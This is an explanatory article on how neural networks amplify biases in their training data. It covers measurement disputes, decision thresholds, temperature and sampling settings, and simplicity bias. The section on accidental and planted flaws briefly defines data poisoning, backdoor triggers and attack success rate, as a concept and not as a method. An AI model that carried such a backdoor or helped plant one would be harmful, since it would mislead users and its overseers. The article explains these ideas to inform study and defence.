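# How neural networks magnify bias and malicious noise in training data, and why no method can yet rule it out

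## What it means for a network to magnify a flaw in its data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. A computer sets the weights by fitting the function to a collection of examples, called the training data, and flaws in those examples can end up in the fitted network. A flaw is often about as large in the network as it was in the data, but sometimes it is larger. Researchers study how this happens in work on bias amplification, where a network's outputs are more skewed than its data, and on data poisoning, where someone tampers with training examples on purpose.

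### Fitting a network to data

Suppose a network must tell whether the person in a photograph is cooking. Each training example pairs a photograph with the correct answer, its label. The network computes features from the pixels. Features are properties that help to tell one input from another, such as a pan, a flame or steam, but also kitchen tiles or long hair. The network then uses the features to compute a probability, say 0.7 for "cooking". A loss function expresses the mismatch between that probability and the label as a single number. With cross-entropy, a very common choice, the loss on a photograph of someone cooking is the negative natural logarithm of the probability for "cooking", so a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

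Gradient descent lowers the loss. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used batches of 128 images and went through the training set 500 times.

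Nothing in this procedure refers to what the task is about. If most of the cooks in the photographs are women, long hair helps predict "cooking", and gradient descent will use it as long as that lowers the loss. A misleading cue is a feature like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

The network outputs a probability, but most uses need a final answer. A separate rule converts one into the other, either by taking the label with the highest probability or by giving "cooking" whenever its probability passes a threshold such as 0.5. This loses information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "cooking". A network with quite accurate probabilities can therefore still give skewed answers.

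### Accidental flaws and planted ones

Bias, or skew, here means an unwanted statistical link between a group and a label or behaviour, either in the data or in the outputs. A group is any set of examples that share an attribute, such as the gender of the person shown or the background of the image. A dataset can be biased even if all its labels are correct, for example if it has more photographs of women cooking than of men cooking.

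Wrong labels are a different flaw, and their effect depends greatly on whether they are random or malicious. Random noise follows no plan, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button once in a hundred images. Some images of cooks are labeled "not cooking" and some of joggers are labeled "cooking", so the errors tend to cancel out. Malicious noise consists of errors chosen by an adversary, who may know the learning method and the rest of the data. These errors need not cancel out, because the adversary can choose them all to push the network in the same direction.

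Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The examples the adversary leaves untouched are called clean data. Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse in general. Others aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger could be a small coloured square in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. They also state a threat model, which specifies what the adversary is assumed to know and control.

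"Magnify" therefore covers two largely unrelated comparisons. For bias, the comparison is between the skew in the training data and the skew in the model's output, measured in the same unit. For poisoning, it is between the share of bad examples and the size of their effect. If one training example in a thousand carried a trigger, and the planted behaviour then appeared on nearly every triggered input, the effect would be far out of proportion to the share of bad examples, yet on ordinary inputs the model might be no more skewed than its data. Conversely, a network can amplify a bias without any tampering. The attack success rate is a fairly clear measure of poisoning, but researchers have argued about how to measure bias amplification since it was first reported.

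### Cooking, ovens and keyboards

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term to *Men Also Like Shopping* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). They used 212 verbs and about 60,000 images from imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the activity shown and who performs it. They also used photographs from MS-COCO, taking 66 kinds of object and inferring people's gender from the captions. They placed a conditional random field on top of a standard image network. This model scores the activity and the person jointly, so the guess about one affects the guess about the other.

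Cooking is their best-known case. In the imSitu training set a man is the cook in 33% of the cooking images and a woman in the rest. In the trained model's predictions, a man is the cook in 16%. (In their abstract Zhao and colleagues give the same finding as "over 33%" growing to 68%. Those numbers fit the gap between women and men, 67 minus 33 and 84 minus 16, and readers easily mistake them for shares.)

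Zhao and colleagues defined a verb's bias score as the number of images in which it goes with a man, divided by the number in which it goes with a man or a woman. For each verb, they measured how much the score for the gender favoured in training rose in the predictions on unseen images. The average rise was 0.050, or five percentage points. Cooking, at 17 points, is therefore far from typical, and only 45.75% of the verbs showed any amplification. The average rise was larger, at 0.072, for verbs with a training score above 0.7 for one gender. "Tuning" went from 88% men in training to 100% in the predictions, and "serving" went from 40% to 12%. For objects in MS-COCO, the paper gives an average rise of 0.036 in the text and 0.032 in the results table.

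Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the released MS-COCO predictions in *Directional Bias Amplification* and found several flaws in this score. One is that it ignores how common each group is. Men make up 71% of the people in MS-COCO but appear in only 56% of the images with an oven, so ovens are in fact associated with women. The score counts this as a link between ovens and men. When the model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, the score therefore came out at minus 0.10, as if the bias had shrunk.

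The score also doesn't distinguish between guessing the object from the person's gender and guessing the gender from the object. In one example, the share of men among predicted keyboard images rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the network predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, but predicted "man" too often in photographs of keyboards. The fault was in the gender prediction, so a repair aimed at the object detector would have missed it.

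The model answered "man" for 75.6% of images when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the decision threshold, which turns the model's probabilities into final answers, until the two shares matched. The measured amplification on MS-COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001, while the method Zhao and colleagues had designed to correct it only reduced it to 0.021. At least on this dataset, then, most of the measured amplification came from where the threshold was set and did not require the weights to be more biased than the data.

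### A measure with a direction

The replacement that Wang and Russakovsky proposed has two versions, one for each direction of influence. The version in widest use here runs from group to label and asks how far membership of a group shifts the predicted label. As Hall and colleagues state it, with A the set of groups and T the set of labels:

BiasAmp(A→T) = 1/(|A| × |T|) × the sum, over every group a and label t, of [ y × Δ − (1 − y) × Δ ]

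Δ is the share of group a for which the model predicts t, minus the share of group a whose true label is t. The switch y is 1 if a and t occur together in the data more often than they would if they were independent, and 0 otherwise. It only sets the sign, so that a strengthened link counts as positive whether a and t occur together more or less often than chance in the data.

In a dataset with two groups of equal size, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have a positive label. A model trained on this data predicts "positive" for 75% of the first group and 25% of the second.

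| Group and label | True share | Predicted share | Δ | y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, positive | 60% | 75% | +0.15 | 1 | +0.15 |
| First, negative | 40% | 25% | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Second, positive | 40% | 25% | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Second, negative | 60% | 75% | +0.15 | 1 | +0.15 |

The sum is 0.60, and dividing it by the four combinations gives an amplification of 0.15. With two groups and two labels, the measure is half the growth in the gap between the groups, which here grew from 20 points to 50. The result would be zero if the model had predicted 60% and 40%, and minus 0.10, a reduction in bias, if it had predicted 50% for both groups.

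In the example, the model must be wrong about at least 15% of each group, because it predicts more positives than there are in the first group and fewer than there are in the second. Amplification in this sense always consists of errors, so a perfectly accurate classifier has none. Unlike several other fairness goals, reducing amplification therefore does not conflict with accuracy in principle.

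### A measure of unequal error

Some researchers use the same phrase for something else. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, were interested in groups for which a model makes more mistakes, and they asked whether training on everybody at once makes that gap worse. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turned the idea into the following definition:

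- The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap in average test error between two models, one trained and tested only on the first group, the other only on the second.
- The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap in average test error between the same two groups under one shared model, trained on both.
- The Amplification of Difficulty Disparity (ADD) is ODD divided by EDD. A value above 1 counts as amplification.

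Suppose separate models err on 10% of the first group and 14% of the second, while a shared model errs on 9% and 17%. The gap grows from 4 points to 8, so ADD is 8/4, or 2. Some groups are harder to classify than others, perhaps because their images are more varied, and dividing by the gap under separate models is meant to correct for that intrinsic difficulty.

The table shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose its model makes only the errors it has to, wrongly giving a positive label to 15% of the first group and wrongly denying one to 15% of the second. The error rates are equal, so ODD is zero, and ADD is also zero as long as separate models would have shown some gap. Yet the directional measure is 0.15. The second group would have good reason to complain about losing positive labels, but ADD would not reflect that loss.

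Bell and Sagun built the opposite case. They combined two groups of images into one task, an easy pair of classes (flowers against aquatic mammals) and a hard pair (medium-sized mammals against carnivores), with equal numbers of each and no link between group and label. The shared network classified the training images of both groups perfectly, but on new images it was less accurate on the hard group, and the gap was wider than separate training would predict. The directional measure cannot detect this gap, because when group and label are exactly independent in the data, its terms cancel to zero whatever the model predicts.

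Because of that last property, the measure misses more than unequal error. If the data is perfectly balanced and a model labels 80% of one group positive and 20% of the other, the measure is still zero, because there was no existing bias to enlarge. ADD has a different limitation. It is a ratio of gaps, so it doesn't show how high the error rates are. If separate models err on 10% of one group and 14% of the other, and a shared model errs on 5% and 11%, ADD is 1.5 although both groups are better off with the shared model.

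### Zero amplification against what?

A model that does not amplify bias may still reproduce all the bias in its data. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its amplification is close to zero at almost every threshold, but it wrongly marks people as high-risk at widely different rates in the two racial groups they compared. The labels also typically come from arrest records with a biased history, so matching them is not the goal.

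They also show how much measured amplification depends on the reference. They had a language model, FitBERT, fill in blanks in sentences about occupations and pronouns, and measured how strongly the occupation influenced the pronoun. They compared the same completed sentences with three references. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", and 0.037 relative to how often the words occur together in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data. There was no amplification relative to US labour statistics.

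Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can reach the same accuracy with noticeably different amounts of bias, so a single run is weak evidence of how much bias to expect. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

### The dispute over image generators

Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt, raise all of these difficulties. Many claims that they amplify stereotypes are based on comparing their pictures with the labour market. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) makes this comparison for four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. Women are 48% of scientists in US workforce figures but between 1% and 18% of the generated ones. Averaged over occupations, the share of women in the four versions' pictures is 20 to 31 percentage points below the real share. Other comparisons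 give less uniform results. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which covers 75 professions, finds significant exaggeration for stereotypically male jobs and almost none for stereotypically female ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that in occupations where women are the majority, models of the Flux family more often enlarged that majority, while Stable Diffusion models more often shrank it.

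Such numbers cannot show whether a network magnified anything, because the images it was trained on may already have shown few women scientists. Finding out requires comparing its output with its training data, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 images for each of 62 occupations and four gender-neutral prompts, and compared them with images from the model's training set, LAION, whose captions mention the same occupation. They measured amplification as how much further the share of women was from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. They first found an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points. For engineers, the share of women was 25% in the training images and 10% in the generated ones.

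More than half of the training captions (59.5%) state the person's gender, and people tend to state it when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the images of female mechanics have captions that mention gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. The test prompts never mention gender. Among the training images of engineers whose captions don't mention it either, 10% show women, the same share as in the images the model generated.

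Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the comparison in steps. Average amplification fell to 8.66 points when they used only captions that do not state gender, to 6.76 when they used captions similar to the prompts, and to 4.35 with both restrictions. It dropped to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. That figure somewhat understates amplification, because a caption that says "female mechanic" specifies the gender to show; for captions without gender words, it was 2.05. Even 0.68 is statistically distinguishable from zero, so some amplification remains.

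A person who types "engineer" still gets 10% women from a model trained on data in which 25% of the engineers are women, so in that sense the output is more skewed than the data. But Seshadri and colleagues make it implausible that training distorted the statistics by much. The network seems to have learned a real regularity, that an engineer whose gender the caption doesn't mention is usually a man, and users then write prompts that don't mention gender either. If so, part of the remedy is to rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as they suggest. Changing only the wording of a prompt can even reverse the skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gives mostly men, and "A photo of an attorney at work" gives mostly women.

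In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of some 200 million people in a version of the training set. They report that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from how often gender and category occur together in the data. This is strong evidence that the data drive the bias, but it is not evidence against amplification, since a model that exactly doubled every skew would fit a straight line perfectly.

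Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence so far inconclusive. They trained generators that take no text prompt on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, then used the same classifier to count attributes in real and generated images. For clear-cut attributes, the smallest average shift was 0.71 points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, the average shift was at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes. Part of that larger shift probably comes from the classifier, because when many images lie close to its dividing line, a slight change in their appearance moves many of them across it. Zhang and colleagues also count shifts in either direction alike, so their averages do not distinguish amplification from its opposite.

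Users can vary the sampling settings as well as the prompt. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random static and remove it in steps until a picture remains. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the settings of this process, without changing the trained network. They tested it on handwritten digits whose background colour matches the digit in a known share of the training images. The share of matching pictures fell below that of the training data when the pictures had to follow the requested digit only loosely, and rose above it when they had to follow it strictly. More steps had a similar effect. The same network can therefore reduce or amplify the bias in its data, depending on a setting that people usually choose for speed and picture quality. For Stable Diffusion and the prompt "lawyer", changing only the number of steps moved the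 share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues did not measure the share in LAION, the training data, so they cannot say which of these values, if any, counts as amplification.

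## Why choosing the likeliest answer enlarges a skew

A network can amplify a skew even if every probability it computes is correct. Suppose 70% of the labels in a dataset are positive and the features carry no information about which inputs have them. The correct probability of a positive label is then 0.7 for every input. The network is most accurate if it always answers "positive", which raises the share of positives from 70% in the data to 100% in the output. Answering "positive" for a random 70% of the inputs would preserve the share but lower accuracy from 70% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

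Choosing the likeliest answer also widens gaps between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, 60% of the first and 40% of the second have a positive label, and the features show only which group an example belongs to. The most accurate rule is to predict "positive" for everyone in the first group and "negative" for everyone in the second. The gap in positive rates grows from 20 percentage points in the labels to 100 in the predictions, and the directional measure is 0.40.

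### The best possible classifier

Features usually carry some information. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how much amplification remains in that case. They assume two classes, 0 and 1, whose features follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The features have the same spread in both classes and are independent of each other within a class. Amplification, B, is the share of inputs that the classifier labels 1 minus the share that truly belong to class 1, so it concerns classes rather than groups. Their Proposition 1 gives B for the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors any classifier could make on this data:

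B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

- p is the true share of class 1, which is at least 1/2.
- D is the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages, meaning the distance in units of the features' spread. The smaller it is, the more the classes overlap.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.
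- β is the position of the dividing line, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Inputs below it get the label 0.

Class 0 is centred at −D/2, so a fraction Φ(β + D/2) of it falls below the line. Class 1 is centred at D/2, so the fraction of it below the line is Φ(β − D/2). The formula weights both fractions by class size and subtracts them from 1 to get the share labelled 1, then subtracts the true share p.

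With p = 3/4 and D = 1/2, β is −ln(3)/0.5, or about −2.20. The average of class 0 is at −0.25, so the dividing line is almost two standard deviations beyond it. The classifier gives the label 0 to only 2.6% of class 0 and 0.7% of class 1. It therefore labels 98.8% of all inputs as class 1, and B is about 0.24. It is right 75.1% of the time, barely more often than a rule that ignores the features and always answers 1. Better features shrink the effect quickly: the share labelled 1 falls to 89.0% at D = 1 and 78.6% at D = 2. If the classes are equally common, β is zero and so is B, whatever the distance. (Leino and colleagues also found amplification in balanced data, but they trace it to gradient descent overusing weak features.)

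They checked the result on four real datasets that roughly fit the assumptions, using Gaussian Naive Bayes, a classifier built on the same assumptions. The table compares their measurements with the values the formula gives for each dataset's p and D.

| Dataset | D | p | B from the formula | B measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 84.1% |
| Breast cancer | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 94.2% |
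| Diabetes | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 79.9% |
| Drug consumption | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 75.6% |

The formula separates the two datasets with strong amplification from the two with little, but it isn't precise. The breast cancer classifier's accuracy is also far higher than the roughly 83% that the assumptions imply for its p and D. Four datasets chosen for their fit are modest evidence about real data in general, but the basic mechanism follows from arithmetic, so it hardly needs more evidence.

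### The price of keeping the proportions

A perfectly accurate classifier has no amplification, but when the features leave real doubt, the most accurate classifier available can have a lot of it. Any rule that removes this part must sometimes give the less likely answer. There are two obvious ways to do so. One is to move the threshold until the output share matches the data, and the other is to sample, answering "1" with exactly the probability that the network computed. For the example with p = 3/4 and D = 1/2, the results are:

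| Rule | Labelled 1 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Give the likeliest answer | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| Move the threshold | 75% | 68.8% |
| Sample from the probabilities | 75% | 64.2% |

Sampling has another drawback in decisions about people, because two applicants with identical files can get different answers. It also preserves the proportions only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of inputs given a probability of 0.7 are positive.

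In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020), Jia, Meng and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities preserve the skew of the data, using the imSitu photographs and the same kind of model as Zhao and colleagues. Average amplification was 0.097 in the final answers and 0.032 in the probabilities. About two-thirds of it therefore came from choosing the likeliest answer, and sampling from the probabilities would have removed that part. When they corrected the probabilities, amplification there fell to −0.005, but the final answers still showed 0.067. They suspect that overfitting caused the original amplification in the probabilities, which became more extreme as training went on.

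Zhao and colleagues had instead constrained the output rates, requiring that, for each verb, the share of men in the predictions stay within five percentage points of the share in training. A program predicts labels for all the images, finds the verbs that break the limit, penalises the overrepresented gender for those verbs, and predicts again, up to 100 times. On the imSitu test images, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025, and the number of verbs outside the limit fell from 149 to 102. Accuracy fell slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%.

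The penalties lowered accuracy much less than matching the rates does in the Gaussian example, where the loss is over six points. This is partly because they change the closest calls first. Switching from an answer with probability q to its only alternative loses 2q − 1 correct answers on average, which is 0.10 for q = 0.55 but 0.90 for q = 0.95. Most photographs probably show the person's gender clearly enough that few answers have to change, whereas nearly a quarter of them do in the Gaussian example. The loss was also small because the method left more than half of the amplification in place.

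The constraint also needs a large batch of test images, since a single prediction has no gender ratio, and the answer for one photograph can depend on which others are in the batch. It also relies on the new images having the same proportions as the training data. If men cook more often in the new photographs than in the training data, the constraint pushes correct answers towards the old ratio.

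### Networks that already behave like samplers

Some networks preserve the proportions in their training data without any correction. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to tell animals from objects after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The best possible classifier would call every cat an animal, the likelier label. The network instead called roughly 30% of new cats objects, and its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. In another experiment, they used ten image classes and made some up to ten times as common as others. Several kinds of classifier approximately reproduced the class proportions in their predictions on new images, even classifiers with an error rate of 41%.

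These classifiers had all trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Roughly speaking, such a network gives a new image the label of similar training images, and those labels occur in the original proportions. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this only for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. For neural networks it is a conjecture with experimental support, and it covers only distinctions the network can learn. The cat result disappeared when they stopped training early or used a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs.

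Extreme probabilities therefore need not skew the totals, provided the extremes fall on each label in the right proportion. But networks that preserve the proportions this way lose accuracy, as sampling does, because they reproduce random label noise that a classifier with less extreme probabilities would have averaged out.

### Temperature

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Most other rules pick at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T.

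Suppose a model gives "he" a 60% chance and "she" a 40% chance of being the next word in a story, odds of 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, and "he" appears in 69% of the stories.

| Temperature | Odds | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |
| near 0 (greedy) | unlimited | 100% |

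Top-p truncation keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total is at least p. With p = 0.9, it leaves the 60:40 split unchanged but turns a 92:8 split into 100:0.

Measurements on real models show smaller effects. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. The share with a female protagonist was 78.6% at T = 1 and 81.7% with greedy decoding. This average may hide larger shifts in individual occupations, if some moved towards women and others towards men. *SPAGBias* (2026), a test of which places language models associate with each gender, reports that temperature had a limited effect in most models. The exception was a DeepSeek model that gave "man" and "woman" nearly equal probabilities, where low temperature widened the gap. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language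 models* (2026) reports that the pronouns chosen by GPT-OSS-20B followed stereotypes less closely at higher temperature, but only when the preceding text had not suggested a gender.

*DIF* (2025) found no clear relationship between temperature and implicit bias. However, it took the most common of three sampled answers as the model's answer, which itself favours the most likely answer and so would hide part of any effect of temperature.

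Raising the temperature does little to weaken a strong preference. An option with a probability of 99% at T = 1 still has about 96% at T = 1.5. Consistent with this, *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o kept favouring the digit 7 across 1,000 separate queries even as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. Higher temperatures also make unlikely tokens more common throughout the text, including wrong ones. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with those of real populations, used a temperature of 0.9 partly to limit invalid responses.

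### Which word to keep

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill it in over several steps, so the sampler chooses which blanks to fill at each step as well as which words to write. By default, LLaDA draws a token for every blank and keeps the most probable draws. A less likely word can be drawn and then discarded, so the output is skewed even at T = 1. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier gender by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% chance of the other gender to 22%.

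Che and colleagues measured the skew against the probabilities the model gave before writing anything. For a story about a manager, LLaDA gave a female protagonist a 66% probability, but only 21% of the finished stories had one. Favouring the likelier option cannot explain this reversal. They found that when the model starts by filling in the positions it is most confident about, it also tends to write context that suggests a man before any pronoun appears. On prompts where the model was nearly balanced between men and women, the share of men rose from 55% to 80% when it filled in four tokens per step instead of one, which people do for speed.

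A one-line change stops the sampler from discarding unlikely draws, but it doesn't remove the effect of the order. Raising the temperature as well brought the output close to the model's probabilities only at settings where the text became incoherent, with Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters in most of the English stories. Che and colleagues instead draw the protagonist's gender first, either from the model's own probabilities or from a chosen target. They then place the pronoun in the text and let the usual sampler write the rest. These stories matched the model's probabilities closely and scored higher for fluency than the default sampler's.

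There is no trade-off with accuracy here, because a manager in a story has no correct gender. However, the method requires someone to know in advance which choice to protect, and Che and colleagues tested it only in English and on choices that a single token can express. If nobody intervenes, the added skew passes to any later model trained on the generated text.

### Image generators with the weights held fixed

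Roos and colleagues showed that sampling settings matter for pictures too, in experiments with coloured digits and Stable Diffusion. They also trained a generator on face images, where 95% of the "young" images show women and 95% of the "old" ones show men.

The setting that makes a picture follow the requested class more or less strictly is the guidance scale, w. At each step the network estimates how to change the picture, once with the class given and once without it. The sampler uses

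estimate with class + w × (estimate with class − estimate without class)

so a larger w exaggerates whatever sets the class apart. If a digit nearly always has a red background, that includes the red, which would explain why strict guidance amplified the skew.

In one run on digits, changing only the number of steps raised the share of matching pictures from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality. Both values are below the 99.5% reported for that run's training data, so they show that the number of steps has a strong effect, not that the model amplified the skew. On the faces, the model reduced the skew with fewer steps but amplified it with more.

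In the small models, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler injected fresh noise, and more noise increased the skew. In text generation, by contrast, raising the temperature adds randomness and weakens the majority. Roos and colleagues suggest that most paths from static to a finished picture lead to a common kind of picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on such a path than to leave one. Noise injected very early or very late made almost no difference, which fits their observation that the background colour settles between those stages. They did not test the explanation directly, and they mostly varied one setting at a time.

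It is also unclear how many sampling steps best show what a network learned. Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number comes closest, because it follows the network's estimates with the least numerical error. If so, some of these networks had learned a stronger skew than their data contained, and sampling with fewer steps was hiding it. For Stable Diffusion, the picture-quality score levelled off after relatively few steps, but the share of male lawyers kept rising with further steps.

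## Why training favours easy but misleading cues

The rule that picks the final answer can skew the results even when the probabilities are accurate, but training can also distort the probabilities themselves. Gradient descent tends to learn features that are simple to compute before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, where "bias" means a tendency of the training method, not a skew against a group. If the simple feature is a misleading cue, such as kitchen tiles in photographs of cooks, the network can rely on it more than the data warrant.

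### One easy cue and one hard feature

A logistic model with two features shows how this happens. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With cross-entropy loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weight wⱼ by

learning rate × average over the examples of [ y × xⱼ × (1 − q) ]

where q is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. The factor 1 − q is the same for both features. Once q has risen from 50% to 99%, an example has only a fiftieth of its original influence on every weight, whichever feature produced the confidence.

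Suppose both features always agree with the label y, but x₁ = 3y is three times as large as x₂ = y. The larger feature is the easy cue, because the same change in its weight moves the score three times as far. Its weight also grows three times as fast, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. In the table, both weights start at zero, and time is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate. The last column is for a model that has only the hard feature, x₂.

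| Time | Probability of correct label | Score from easy cue | Score from hard feature | Score from hard feature, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

At first, the easy cue barely slows learning of the hard feature. By time 10, the hard feature contributes only about a fifth as much as it would have alone, because the easy cue has already removed most of the loss. If the cue points to the wrong label in a new example, the model gives the correct label a probability of only 2.5%, even though the hard feature still points to it.

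This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where the common features of a class slow the learning of its rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's final response to the second. They proved that a stronger feature does this to a weaker one when training couples the two. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

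Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. The researchers then penalised large output scores, so that the network could not become very confident from colour alone, and accuracy on the coloured test images rose to 68.4%. This network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the shapes. The result shows that the training data contained enough information about shape, but because the penalty was tuned using the test images, it doesn't show that a practitioner could expect 68%.

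A network that learns a simple feature can learn almost nothing from more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial datasets that combine one simple feature with several complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones did not affect it.

None of this hurts performance as long as new data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression involves a trade-off between reliance on a misleading cue and error on data like the training data, so the cue can improve predictions on such data. Pezeshki and colleagues suspect that starvation also protects against overfitting because it keeps minor features out of the model.

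In the table, the easy cue matched every label, but most real cues have exceptions. If the model at time 10 were given a training example with the cue reversed, 1 − q would be 0.975, about 95 times the value for an ordinary example. Exceptions therefore keep pushing the model to learn something besides the easy cue. The size of this effect depends on how many exceptions there are, how large the network is and how long it trains.

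### The inverted images

Hall and colleagues varied such conditions one at a time. To create groups that were easy to recognise but irrelevant to the task, they turned some of the images into photographic negatives. Most of their experiments used Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, or CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They made each dataset a yes-or-no task by labelling a random half of its classes positive, and averaged the results over 20 such assignments. They used residual networks, a standard design for images, with 18 layers for Fashion MNIST and usually 110 for CIFAR-100.

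Hall and colleagues set the skew with a parameter ε, inverting a share 1/2 − ε of the positive images and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones in both the training and test data. At ε = 0.3, these shares are 20% and 80%, and the rates of positive labels among inverted and uninverted images differ by 60 percentage points. A network that relied only on inversion would be right 80% of the time, but its predictions would widen that gap to 100 points. This gives 0.20 on the directional measure, the maximum at this ε. In general, the maximum is 1/2 − ε.

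On the clothing images, the networks did not amplify the skew at ε = 0, where there is none, or at ε = 0.5, where it is already complete. They amplified it at every value in between, and the amplification generally grew with ε until ε came close to 0.5. On CIFAR-100, amplification peaked at a lower ε, and at ε = 0.5 the networks slightly reduced the skew. Hall and colleagues think this is because networks cannot always tell whether a photograph is inverted. A network trained only to detect inversion was right on 96% of the CIFAR-100 images and 100% of the clothing images.

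Amplification also changed greatly during training. With ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, it was strongest early on. The network quickly became accurate on images that followed the skew, while its accuracy on the exceptions started very low and rose slowly. Amplification declined as the network learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly towards the end. One would expect this order from simplicity bias, and it matters for models that are too expensive to train until they stop improving.

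Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the roles. The network now had to predict inversion, and the objects defined the groups. This made the task easier than recognising the group, and the network reduced the skew early in training. Most of this reduction disappeared later, as the network began to use the objects too.

In another test, each image was a blend of two photographs, one determining the label and the other the group. Networks reduced the skew when the group photograph was faint. The measure of amplification began to rise once the group photograph was the more visible of the two, and became positive as it grew more dominant. In these experiments, then, a skew in the data was amplified only when the group was also easier to recognise than the label.

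Hall and colleagues varied the network's depth from 8 to 110 layers, its width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and the weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero and so limits what the network can fit. In each case amplification was lowest in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. Their explanation is that a weak network can extract only the easy cue, whereas a powerful one extracts both features and uses inversion to make its predictions more confident.

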